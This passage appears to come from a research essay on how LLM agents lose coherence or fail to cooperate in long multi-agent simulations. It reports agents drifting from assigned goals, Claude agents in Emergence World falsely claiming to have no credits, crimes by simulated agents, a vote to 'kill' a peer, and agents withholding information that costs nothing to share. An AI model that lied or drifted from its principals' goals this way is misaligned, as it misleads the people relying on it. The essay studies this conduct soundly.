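| Needed on day 15 | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All coherent | 3% | practically 0% |
| At least 80% coherent | 40% | 2% |
| At least 60% coherent | 86% | 99% |

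In a large population, the share of coherent agents will be close to 71%. An institution that needs only 60% of its members to be coherent becomes less likely to fail as it grows, while one that needs 80% becomes almost certain to fail. Majority voting can tolerate many incoherent members, but an agreement that everyone enforces by grim trigger is about as fragile as possible, because the first lapse ends it.

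Even for fragile agreements, a larger population delays progress more than it blocks it. For ten agents to have the same chance as one of completing a run without derailments, each needs a half-life ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. If half-lives doubled every four months, like METR's recent time horizons, that would take about 13 months, or about 23 at the older pace of seven months. Nobody has shown that half-lives follow either pace. Going from ten agents to a thousand would add 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at the faster pace. If researchers enlarge their populations as quickly as agents' half-lives grow, runs will remain as likely to derail as they are now.

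### When agents fail together or help each other

Real agents don't derail independently, since agents that run on the same model may misread the same email in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents sharing a base model or tools may show correlated failures, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three-part systems for detecting intrusions and predicting hospital readmissions, where joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would imply. The parts were conventional machine-learning classifiers, so the figure shouldn't be used in calculations about language models.

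Correlated failures can sometimes help a group. If the ten agents with 30-day half-lives always derailed together, the chance of getting through 15 days with no derailment would rise from 3% to 71%, but the chance of having at least six intact would fall from 86% to 71%. Using copies of one model is therefore an advantage when a single lapse would make the whole group fail, and a disadvantage when the group needs only a majority intact.

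Contagion does more damage, because the first derailment leads to many more. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one agent makes an error and passes it on, and the next agent accepts it as a premise where a human colleague might have questioned it. If every derailment spread like this, the group with the three-day half-life would usually collapse within the first week.

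Peers can also notice errors and repair them. Suppose they take a day on average to correct a derailed agent. At any moment, each agent would then have about a 2% chance of being derailed, and the chance that all ten were coherent would be 80% instead of 3%. Doubling the half-life would raise that chance only from 3% to 18%. The 80% figure depends on repair always working and on derailed agents doing no lasting harm in the meantime. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when interaction amplifies errors and when it dampens them.

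### Inheriting a weaker agent's drift

There is better evidence on one kind of contagion, in which a strong model takes over from a weak one and continues its mistakes. The experiments use a simulated investment fund that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built to measure goal drift. An agent might be told to maximize profit while messages from stakeholders press it to prioritize emissions instead. Every agent that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some degree.

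In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Their drift score is 0 when all of the fund's money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 when all of it is in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps of pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. On this evidence alone, drift looks solved in newer models.

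The researchers then had each newer model continue a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more steps and with ten random seeds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had just shown no drift of their own, continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

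In a harder variant, the agent had instructions to minimize emissions until the fund passed a threshold and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini played the first phase and the ten steps after it, then a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero within ten steps. The other models mostly identified the goal correctly and put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks, but they never sold the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

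Some of this reflects ambiguous instructions more than incoherence, since an agent might reasonably think they cover only new money. Menon and colleagues tested prompts with and without an explicit statement that the instructions apply to the whole budget, including stocks already held. Adding the statement took GPT-5-mini from struggling to being consistently on target, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

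The effect was also much weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to go by medical need. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B kept deviating noticeably from its goal in the simpler test, and only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in the test where the goal changed. Menon and colleagues favour the explanation that sorting a queue leaves fewer ways to be partly wrong than managing a portfolio does. They ran only five seeds in this setting.

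The experiment is more like upgrading the model mid-run than like a mixed population. The newer model read GPT-4o-mini's decisions as its own past decisions, whereas an agent at the lake would read them as another agent's and might distrust them. But shared records are common in groups of agents, and an agent that joins late has little else to go on. A researcher who replaces a confused agent with a stronger model should probably also clean up the history that the new model inherits.

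### Five simulated towns

The largest test of this in a population is Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues' 15-day simulation of five towns with ten agents each. Four of the towns each ran on a single model. In the fifth, two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles and the rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

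Each agent's energy ran down constantly, and an agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three, and could earn more by persuading their neighbours that they deserved a grant, or simply steal them. At the town hall they could propose and vote on laws, and a proposal with 70% support took effect, even if it called for removing a resident. IFLScience quotes the company's totals for punches, thefts and arson, which are in the table with the survivors and votes:

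| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | few proposals, high approval |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | most votes of any town, close to deadlock |

The Grok town died out within four days, and the GPT-5-mini town lasted seven, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*.

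In every town with a single model, either all ten agents survived or none did. Shared weaknesses and contagion would each produce that pattern, but so would a model whose agents are generally good or bad at surviving. With one published run per model, we can't tell these explanations apart.

Deaths are also an imperfect measure of derailment. The GPT-5-mini agents most resembled the vending-machine agents that stopped selling, because they failed to act on a prompt that showed their energy level every turn and warned in capitals that they would die at zero. GPT-5-mini was one of the two models that best resisted inherited drift in the trading simulation, though that steadiness didn't carry over to a setting with 120 tools and no assigned target. All ten Gemini agents survived, but Akkil and colleagues classify their town as a case of "shared hallucination", because the agents built elaborate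 stories together that didn't match the state of the world. If coherence means acting in ways that fit one's situation, the town was less coherent than its survival rate suggests.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits said it had none, announced that it was about to shut down and asked its neighbours for one. The agents are unlikely to have forgotten their balances, since the prompt also displayed them on every turn. These lies look like coherent choices, and a researcher who counted only crimes would have missed them.

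The violence is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) quotes the simulation's creators as saying that agents "begin exploring the boundaries" over long runs. But the prompt encouraged agents to explore, and it listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, while also describing violence as criminal. One agent's assigned role was to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. An agent that punched its neighbour may have been confused or aggressive, or it may have been following contradictory instructions as well as anyone could.

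The comparison between the mixed town and the others is more informative, because the same models received the same kind of instructions in different company. These are the shares of each model's actions that were crimes:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

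Only the change for Grok is large. The three Grok agents committed ten crimes in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at the rate from their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the norms of a mostly peaceful population restrained them. Fewer provocations would also explain the drop, since violence among ten Grok agents could lead to more violence. Claude's increase consists of three crimes by one agent, in more than 8,000 actions by the two Claude agents. Three crimes are too few to show that worse-behaved agents influenced it.

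Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, and the other eight agents committed 21 between them. (The company's total of 352 is higher, perhaps because of a different run or a different way of counting.) If crime is a sign of incoherence here, the incoherence was concentrated in two agents, yet most of the town still died.

An episode in the mixed town shows how agents can reinforce a shared error. The survivors passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall's records marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The agents still spent several days preparing for the arrival, writing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter about how Lux would make their decisions more robust. The false premise came from an official record, and each new document made it seem more credible. The three agents ran for two weeks,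 so they had plenty of time to check the list of residents.

Akkil and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from these results. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and the Grok agents ran on a version without reasoning. The figures come from one representative run per town, although repeated runs were broadly similar. Every town started with ten agents, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether larger populations are more fragile.

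Emergence has since run a second version for 16 days with seven towns, this time adding shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, according to Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group. A majority vote protects a group when a few members go wrong independently, but it didn't protect this agent because the voters had all accepted the same false claim.

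## Which findings newer models overturn and which they leave standing

Each of the simulated towns ran on one generation of models, so the results can't show which failures will persist in newer ones. GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a natural resource, is more useful because several groups have run versions of it with newer models since 2024. Its best-known finding is that even the best model kept the resource from running out in only about half of its runs. That figure no longer holds for newer models, but some of the other findings do.

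### The original lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts five agents in charge of a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents decide privately how much to catch, find out what the others took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics.

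If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), as long as that is below the limit. The stock doesn't shrink if

2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2.

So the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent. There is little room for error. If each agent takes 11 tons, the stock at the start of each month goes from 100 to 90 to 70 to 30 tons, and in the fourth month there aren't enough fish for each agent to take 11 tons again.

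Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times in each of the three settings. GPT-4o did best, with its agents lasting all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus agents lasted in seven runs and GPT-4-turbo agents in six. Most of the models never reached 12 months in any run. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku agents used up the resource in the first month every time.

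Piatti and colleagues attribute most of this apparent greed to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. One remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same, and it made the agents last significantly longer. But the sentence gave the amount, h/2, already calculated, so the agents did not have to work it out themselves. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried a wider range of prompts and found that those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, which suggests that much of the apparent greed was probably miscalculation.

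### Reruns with newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery part of the experiment, with three runs per setup. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all 12 months in every run, in line with the original fishery results. GPT-4o's overall survival rate in the original study was only 53% because it also covered the pasture and the river, where models did worse. Comparing a newer model's fishery record with that 53% would therefore overstate the progress.

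Curvo and colleagues also added four newer models. DeepSeek-V3 survived every run, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed every run. GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months with the universalization sentence, up from one month without it.

They then mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in groups of five. GPT-4o-mini agents on their own had each taken 20 tons in the first month, before anyone could talk. If they do the same in a mixed group while the DeepSeek agents take 10 tons each, the stock at the start of the second month is easy to calculate:

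| GPT-4o-mini agents out of five | Calculated stock in month 2 | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 tons | all |
| 2 | 60 tons | one in three |
| 3 | 40 tons | none |
| 4 | 20 tons | none |

After the first discussion, the GPT-4o-mini agents often agreed to catch less, but by then they had already done much of the damage. The lake could still recover, since 20 tons would grow back to 80 in two months without fishing, but the groups that failed didn't cut their catch enough for that to happen. Models that succeeded among copies of themselves could also fail in mixed groups. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with a single GPT-4o-mini agent lost the lake in every run, after about four months on average.

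Another variation suggests that some of the original failures depended more on the story than on the structure of the problem. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house, where agents had to clear trash before it made the house unlivable. The two problems were mathematically equivalent, but most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for all 12 months.

### A fishery where agents can starve

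Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the game harder with a version called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which each of the five agents needs seven tons of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and if these run out it leaves the game permanently. In some runs the agents can also make laws, which they write as short computer programs. A checker tests each program, and if a majority votes for it, it runs automatically in every later round. A law can cap catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

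The measure of success is stricter too. In the original, a run counted as a success if the lake survived. Here the run also has to finish without anyone starving, although the group may expel members. Rehm ran eight models five times each in three versions of the lake:

| Version | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
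| Abundant | 50 tons | 35 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 tons | 35 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal | falls to 28 tons | 35 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant fishery with laws, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and two Qwen 3.5 models kept all five agents alive in every run. Without laws, only GPT-5.4 Mini did. These results overturn the idea that only the largest models can sustain the lake, since Mini and Nano are small versions of GPT-5.4.

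Extreme greed by individual agents has almost disappeared as well. In the original study, a single agent caught more than the whole group could sustainably take in 11% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model. In Rehm's runs the figure never exceeded 1.08%, so Rehm replaced the measure with one based on the group's total catch.

Some newer models still fail as older ones did. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the abundant lake in every run without laws, after fewer than three rounds on average. With laws, it succeeded in four runs out of five. But Mistral Small 4 succeeded in three runs without laws and only one with them. Overall, laws added nine successes in 40 runs, a gain that is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for six comparisons.

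The low rates in the other two fisheries say little about coherence, because those games are much harder. In the tight version, the lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, 70 and finally 65. Half of each gives the sustainable catch, and over 12 rounds this comes to

50 + 42.5 + 35 + 9 × 32.5 = 420 tons,

which is exactly what five agents need. They have to save the surplus of 22.5 tons from the first two rounds and spend it over the last nine. In the fatal version, the lake can't feed five agents for long even if they plan perfectly. Rehm found that agents often proposed expelling members but then voted against it, and a separate experiment with fixed ballots examined why.

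GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record also looks like weaker evidence of cooperation when its catches are examined. In the abundant fishery, its agents caught exactly 70% of the sustainable amount, or seven tons each per round, which was the minimum they needed to survive. In the tight fishery without laws, every run ended in round 8, and the total catch still averaged about 35 tons per round. The agents seem to have kept taking seven tons each while the lake shrank. The new survival requirement may have given them a number that happened to be safe in the abundant fishery, whereas agents in the original game had to work out a safe catch themselves.

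Mistral Large 3 had the opposite problem with the abundant lake. Without laws, it preserved the lake in every run, which would have been a perfect score by the original measure. Yet on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived to the end, even though there were enough fish for everyone.

All of these runs had extended reasoning switched off. When Rehm switched it on in the fatal fishery with laws, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. A success rate can therefore go out of date without a new model, if people start using the same model with different settings.

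### From 12 rounds to 120

Twelve rounds are enough to test foresight but too few to test coherence well. An agent that empties the lake in the first month hasn't had time to lose track of anything. Even the successful agents manage only a dozen catches and the conversations in between, while running a vending machine for a year takes thousands of messages. The progress on GovSim shows how quickly a finding about cooperation can become outdated, but not that agents can now cooperate coherently for long.

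In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five agents, all running on the open model Qwen3.5-35B, share a resource without communicating. They prompted each agent to read its role and the state of the resource, work out a fair division for the whole group, and take its own share. In the longer, 12-round games, the pasture lasted for an average of 72% of the rounds with this method and only 21% with a standard one. The polluted river lasted for 84.5% of the rounds with their method and 12% with the standard one.

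Yuan and colleagues then extended the games to 120 rounds. In the fishery, the agents kept the lake at capacity almost to the end and then fished it out, which was sensible because they knew when the game would finish. They did worse in the other two settings, where half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half of the river runs by round 28.

In ordinary rounds of those runs, the agents together took almost exactly half of the resource, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided up all of it instead of half, leaving nothing to grow back. They hadn't gradually become greedier, but in a log of catches that round would look like five agents defecting at once.

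These lapses fit a constant failure rate quite well. A half-life of 12 rounds in the pasture means that about 5.6% of the remaining runs fail each round, and a half-life of 28 rounds at the river means about 2.4%. At those rates, a 12-round game should last on average for 74% of its rounds in the pasture and 88% at the river, close to the reported 72% and 84.5%. A river run would have a 74% chance of surviving 12 rounds but only a 5% chance of surviving 120, and a pasture run would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving 120.

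The lapses also seem to be correlated. If only one agent mistakenly divided the full resource, it would take 20 units instead of 10, and the remaining 40 would grow back to 80. The resource collapses completely only if nearly all the agents make this mistake in the same round, which would be very unlikely if their mistakes were independent. They are probably correlated because the agents share a model and see the same scene. But this evidence comes from one fairly small model, with agents that couldn't talk to each other, and the leading models may well lapse less often.

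### Which claims expire first

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, offers a way to sort findings like these. In this framework, claim currency belongs to each conclusion separately and not to a paper as a whole. An old experiment can remain perfectly good evidence about the system it tested. The trouble starts when people cite it as evidence about "language models" in general. (The "half-lives" of the title are a metaphor, and Iacono does not estimate a rate of decay.)

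Iacono examined 40 studies that came out between July 2025 and July 2026. The *newest* model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun some of their tests on a newer model.

These figures describe 40 studies, not the whole field. Iacono chose them to cover a wide range of topics, found candidates with the help of an AI model, and was the only person to select and code them. Iacono followed no fixed search procedure and changed the coding rules along the way. All 40 studies happened to include an OpenAI model. The audit shows that outdated evidence occurs in many kinds of research, but it can't show how common such evidence is.

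Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all more than a year old. Rehm's eight models were newer, but none has ever led Vending-Bench 2.

Iacono proposes four types of claim, which age at different speeds. This is how some findings about agents fit into them:

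| Type of claim | Example | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | GPT-4o's agents kept the resource alive in 53% of runs | A major new model |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Claude Opus 4.8 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 at its highest reasoning effort | A new model, setting or scaffold |
| Error pattern or mechanism | Summaries lose prohibitions more often than instructions about what to build | A change that removes the cause |
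| Effect on people and institutions | How far people trust AI systems or change their work because of them | Often slower changes, though the model still matters |

Rankings deserve particular suspicion because many are unreliable to begin with. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly resampled the prompts to test whether the order held. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in fewer than half. Rehm's runs have a similar weakness. In the abundant fishery without laws, GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in 80% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, a difference of one run out of five.

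Newer models still show some of the mechanisms behind earlier failures, but not all of them. In the simulated investment fund, several newer models hardly drifted from their goal on their own but still continued drift that GPT-4o-mini had started. In GovSim, individual agents that took more than the whole group's share were once a common cause of collapse, but they have nearly vanished. A mechanism is worth retesting with a few cases chosen to trigger it, because the overall failure rate can fall while the mechanism remains.

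Findings about how agents use institutions such as laws and sanctions should probably count as mechanisms and need the same retesting. Agents change with every model release, unlike the people and organisations that use AI, which are the subject of Iacono's fourth type. The same freedom to make laws helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and seems to have hurt Mistral Small 4. The constraints that an institution has to deal with are more durable, since no future model can catch 35 tons a round indefinitely from a lake that replaces only 28.

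### Models that researchers can no longer run

The cleanest way to check whether an old finding still holds is to run the old and new models in the same scaffold. This separates the effect of the model from the effects of changes in prompts, tools and memory, but it only works while the old model is still available.

Model retirement is already a problem for reproducing the original GovSim results. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, the second-best model in the GovSim test, in January 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-turbo, the third-best, for retirement in October. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the original Vending-Bench and reported its daily fee to the FBI, has been unavailable since October 2025, so nobody can now measure how often it would do so again.

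Wolfrath and colleagues collected 8,931 uses of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 3% of the models were gone at publication, so most papers could be repeated at first. Where a retirement date was known, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Commercial models accounted for 78% of the uses in this sample, and cooperation research may rely on them more or less than medicine does.

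Open models are safer to rely on because anyone can keep a copy of the weights, but a copy is less useful if the model is too large for a research group to run on its own machines. One of the models in Sarkar's study had 675 billion parameters. Sarkar used open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of the eight within ten weeks.

Researchers also stop using models before they have to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 models in more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of a typical model rises after release, peaks and then declines. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter, and the time use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter.

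Part of that trend could be an artefact of when the data end. A model released in 2023 can't show a peak in its fourth year if the record stops in 2025. Trišović also left out models whose use was still rising, which removes the recent models that are slowest to peak and makes recent models as a group look faster. The trend held up when Trišović required models to have reached a minimum age, which makes it more believable, but the exact percentages depend on curves that Trišović fitted to a few years of data per model.

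Research on long runs can take longer than a model stays in use. A group may spend months building a simulated society and many more analysing what its agents did. By the time another group is ready to check whether the society collapsed because of the agents' confusion or their choices, the model may have few remaining users, and the company that made it may have withdrawn it.

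## Failures of cooperation that remain when agents stay coherent

If newer agents lose track of their situation less often, more of their actions in an experiment will be choices. That will help researchers measure the agents' dispositions, but the agents won't necessarily cooperate more. Some agents cooperate less when they can see more of the past, and some withhold help they could give without any loss to themselves. Models that can run a business for a simulated year have agreed to fix prices and then broken the agreements.

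### When a longer record reduces cooperation

In Liu and colleagues' 500-round games, a short record of past rounds helped agents cooperate, but a longer one often undid the benefit. Each agent played against copies of itself, and its prompt listed the moves and payoffs of the most recent rounds. The researchers varied the length of this list from 0 to 80 rounds. The scaffold did not summarise the list, so an agent shown 80 rounds had more information than one shown two.

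One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. The trust game is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which cheating a cooperator can pay twice as much as cooperating. The condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), gives a threshold for each game:

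| Game | T | R | P | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Public goods | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.63 |

The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99%, far above all four thresholds. Yet in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less with 80 visible rounds than with two. These are some of the results, including one of the smallest falls and one case with no fall at all:

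| Model and game | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues call this the "memory curse". The effect is less uniform than the count of 18 suggests, because they counted every combination in which cooperation didn't hold steady at about 95%. In 11 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than half. In the ten combinations they call immune, it stayed above 90% whenever the agents could see at least two rounds. Five of those ten are prisoner's dilemmas, so only two of the seven models showed the curse in that game.

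The paper describes runs that continue with probability 0.99 after each round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, but its own totals fit a fixed length of 500 much better. Seven models, four games, nine memory settings, three repetitions and 500 rounds multiply to 378,000, the number of reasoning traces that the paper reports. With random stopping, runs would last about 100 rounds on average, for a total of about 75,000 traces, and only 0.7% of runs (0.99⁴⁹⁹) would reach round 500. The agents were probably told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and the researchers probably let every game run to round 500.

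The fixed length leaves the incentives intact, since an agent in round 400 still expects a 401st, but it does affect the size of the curse. If games really ended by chance, more than half would be over before an agent had 80 rounds to look back on, so a fixed length gives extra weight to the late rounds, when the record is full. The paper also reports payoffs that weight each round by its chance of being reached in a game that ends by chance. With these weights, GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 193 points per round with two visible rounds to 134 with 80, where 200 is full cooperation and 100 is full defection. Without them, it fell from 189 to 114. The curse appears on both measures but is somewhat milder on the weighted one, which reflects the game the agents thought they were playing.

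### Is it the length of the record or what it contains?

Liu and colleagues tested whether these models get worse in the trust game just because their prompts get longer. That would be an ordinary coherence limit, and better models would probably remove it. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated, leaving only the last two unchanged.

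| Model | Only 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

The last two columns differ even though their prompts are equally long, so length can't be the whole explanation. All five models cooperated more with a long, friendly record (last column) than with a short one (first column), so a long prompt does no obvious harm when the record is friendly. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, most of the benefit was gone, and Llama-4-Scout was back down to 12%.

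But the doctored record gave these agents a false picture of their partner, so their response to it doesn't show that they are disposed to cooperate in a situation they understand. They may also have been continuing a pattern instead of judging a partner. In round 500 of one public goods run, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning only repeated the record of round 499, in which everyone had defected, and the model defected again. It seems to have acted like the agent at the lake, which repeats its last catch without registering that it has a choice.

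In another test, the agents saw the same record but had to answer with only a move, without writing out any reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B, which had cooperated in 6.9% of trust-game rounds with 80 rounds visible, now cooperated in all of them. This also counts against a pure length effect, since the record was just as long. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning generally makes the curse worse, and suggest that writing out a partner's past defections makes it easier for a model to justify retaliating.

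The full results are more mixed than that example, which shows the largest gap in the study. With 80 rounds visible, agents cooperated more without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, less in four and equally in seven. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3% as the record grew, so the curse doesn't depend on it. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time in the public goods game when it reasoned and never when it didn't. Without reasoning, several models settled into always cooperating or always defecting, and an agent that always cooperates on reflex may understand the game no better than one that always defects.

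The third test was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 selected pieces of reasoning about future rounds of the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in the games the model hadn't trained on, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

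The model may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the selected examples ended in a cooperative move. Its results in the traveler's dilemma are partial evidence against this, because A0, the label for cooperating in the training examples, is the label for the *least* cooperative claim in that game. A model that had only learned to write A0 would have done very badly. But the model could still have learned a general habit of being nice rather than thinking ahead. Testing it against an opponent that always defects would help distinguish the two, because an agent that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating with it.

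Liu and colleagues also found that as the record grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words about trust and mutual benefit, while its use of words about risk and betrayal hardly changed. So the agents didn't become obviously more suspicious. They mentioned shared gains less often, but that could be a result of the defection as easily as a cause.

All seven models are open and small by current standards. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest by parameter count, was cursed in three of the four games and Llama-3.3-70B in one, so larger models were not clearly less prone to the curse within this range. Leading models could be more or less prone to it. They may be better at working out why future rounds matter, which seems to help, but they also reason at greater length, which often hurt.

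People may have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which human players also cooperated less when they had a long memory of past rounds. Forgetting a betrayal can have the same effect as forgiving it, and compaction may have had this effect by accident, since a summary that omits a promise can also omit a betrayal. If a group of forgetful agents has avoided conflict at the lake, giving them perfect recall could start a feud, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the new agents are more selfish.

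### Withholding help that costs nothing

Repeated games always leave some doubt about motives, because a defector has something to gain. Yadav and colleagues designed an experiment in which agents gain nothing by withholding help. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each need four pieces of information out of 100, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agent has each piece. An agent can ask for as many pieces as it likes, and the sender loses nothing by sending a piece, because it keeps a copy. The agents are instructed to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

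The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it lacks, answer every request truthfully and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to hand in. Each agent always has two tasks, so ten agents can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17% of that ceiling. Its smaller and weaker relative o3-mini finished 103, or 50%. But a low score could mean that the agents wouldn't help or that they couldn't do the job, so Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time:

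1. They automated the requests. Every round, the software asked the right agents for every missing piece, and the model decided whether to answer. A shortfall here should come from withholding or delaying information, or from altering it.
2. They automated the replies. The software answered every request truthfully, and the model decided what to ask for and when to hand in a task. A shortfall here should come from a lack of competence.

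| Model | Normal run | Automatic requests (tests willingness) | Automatic replies (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

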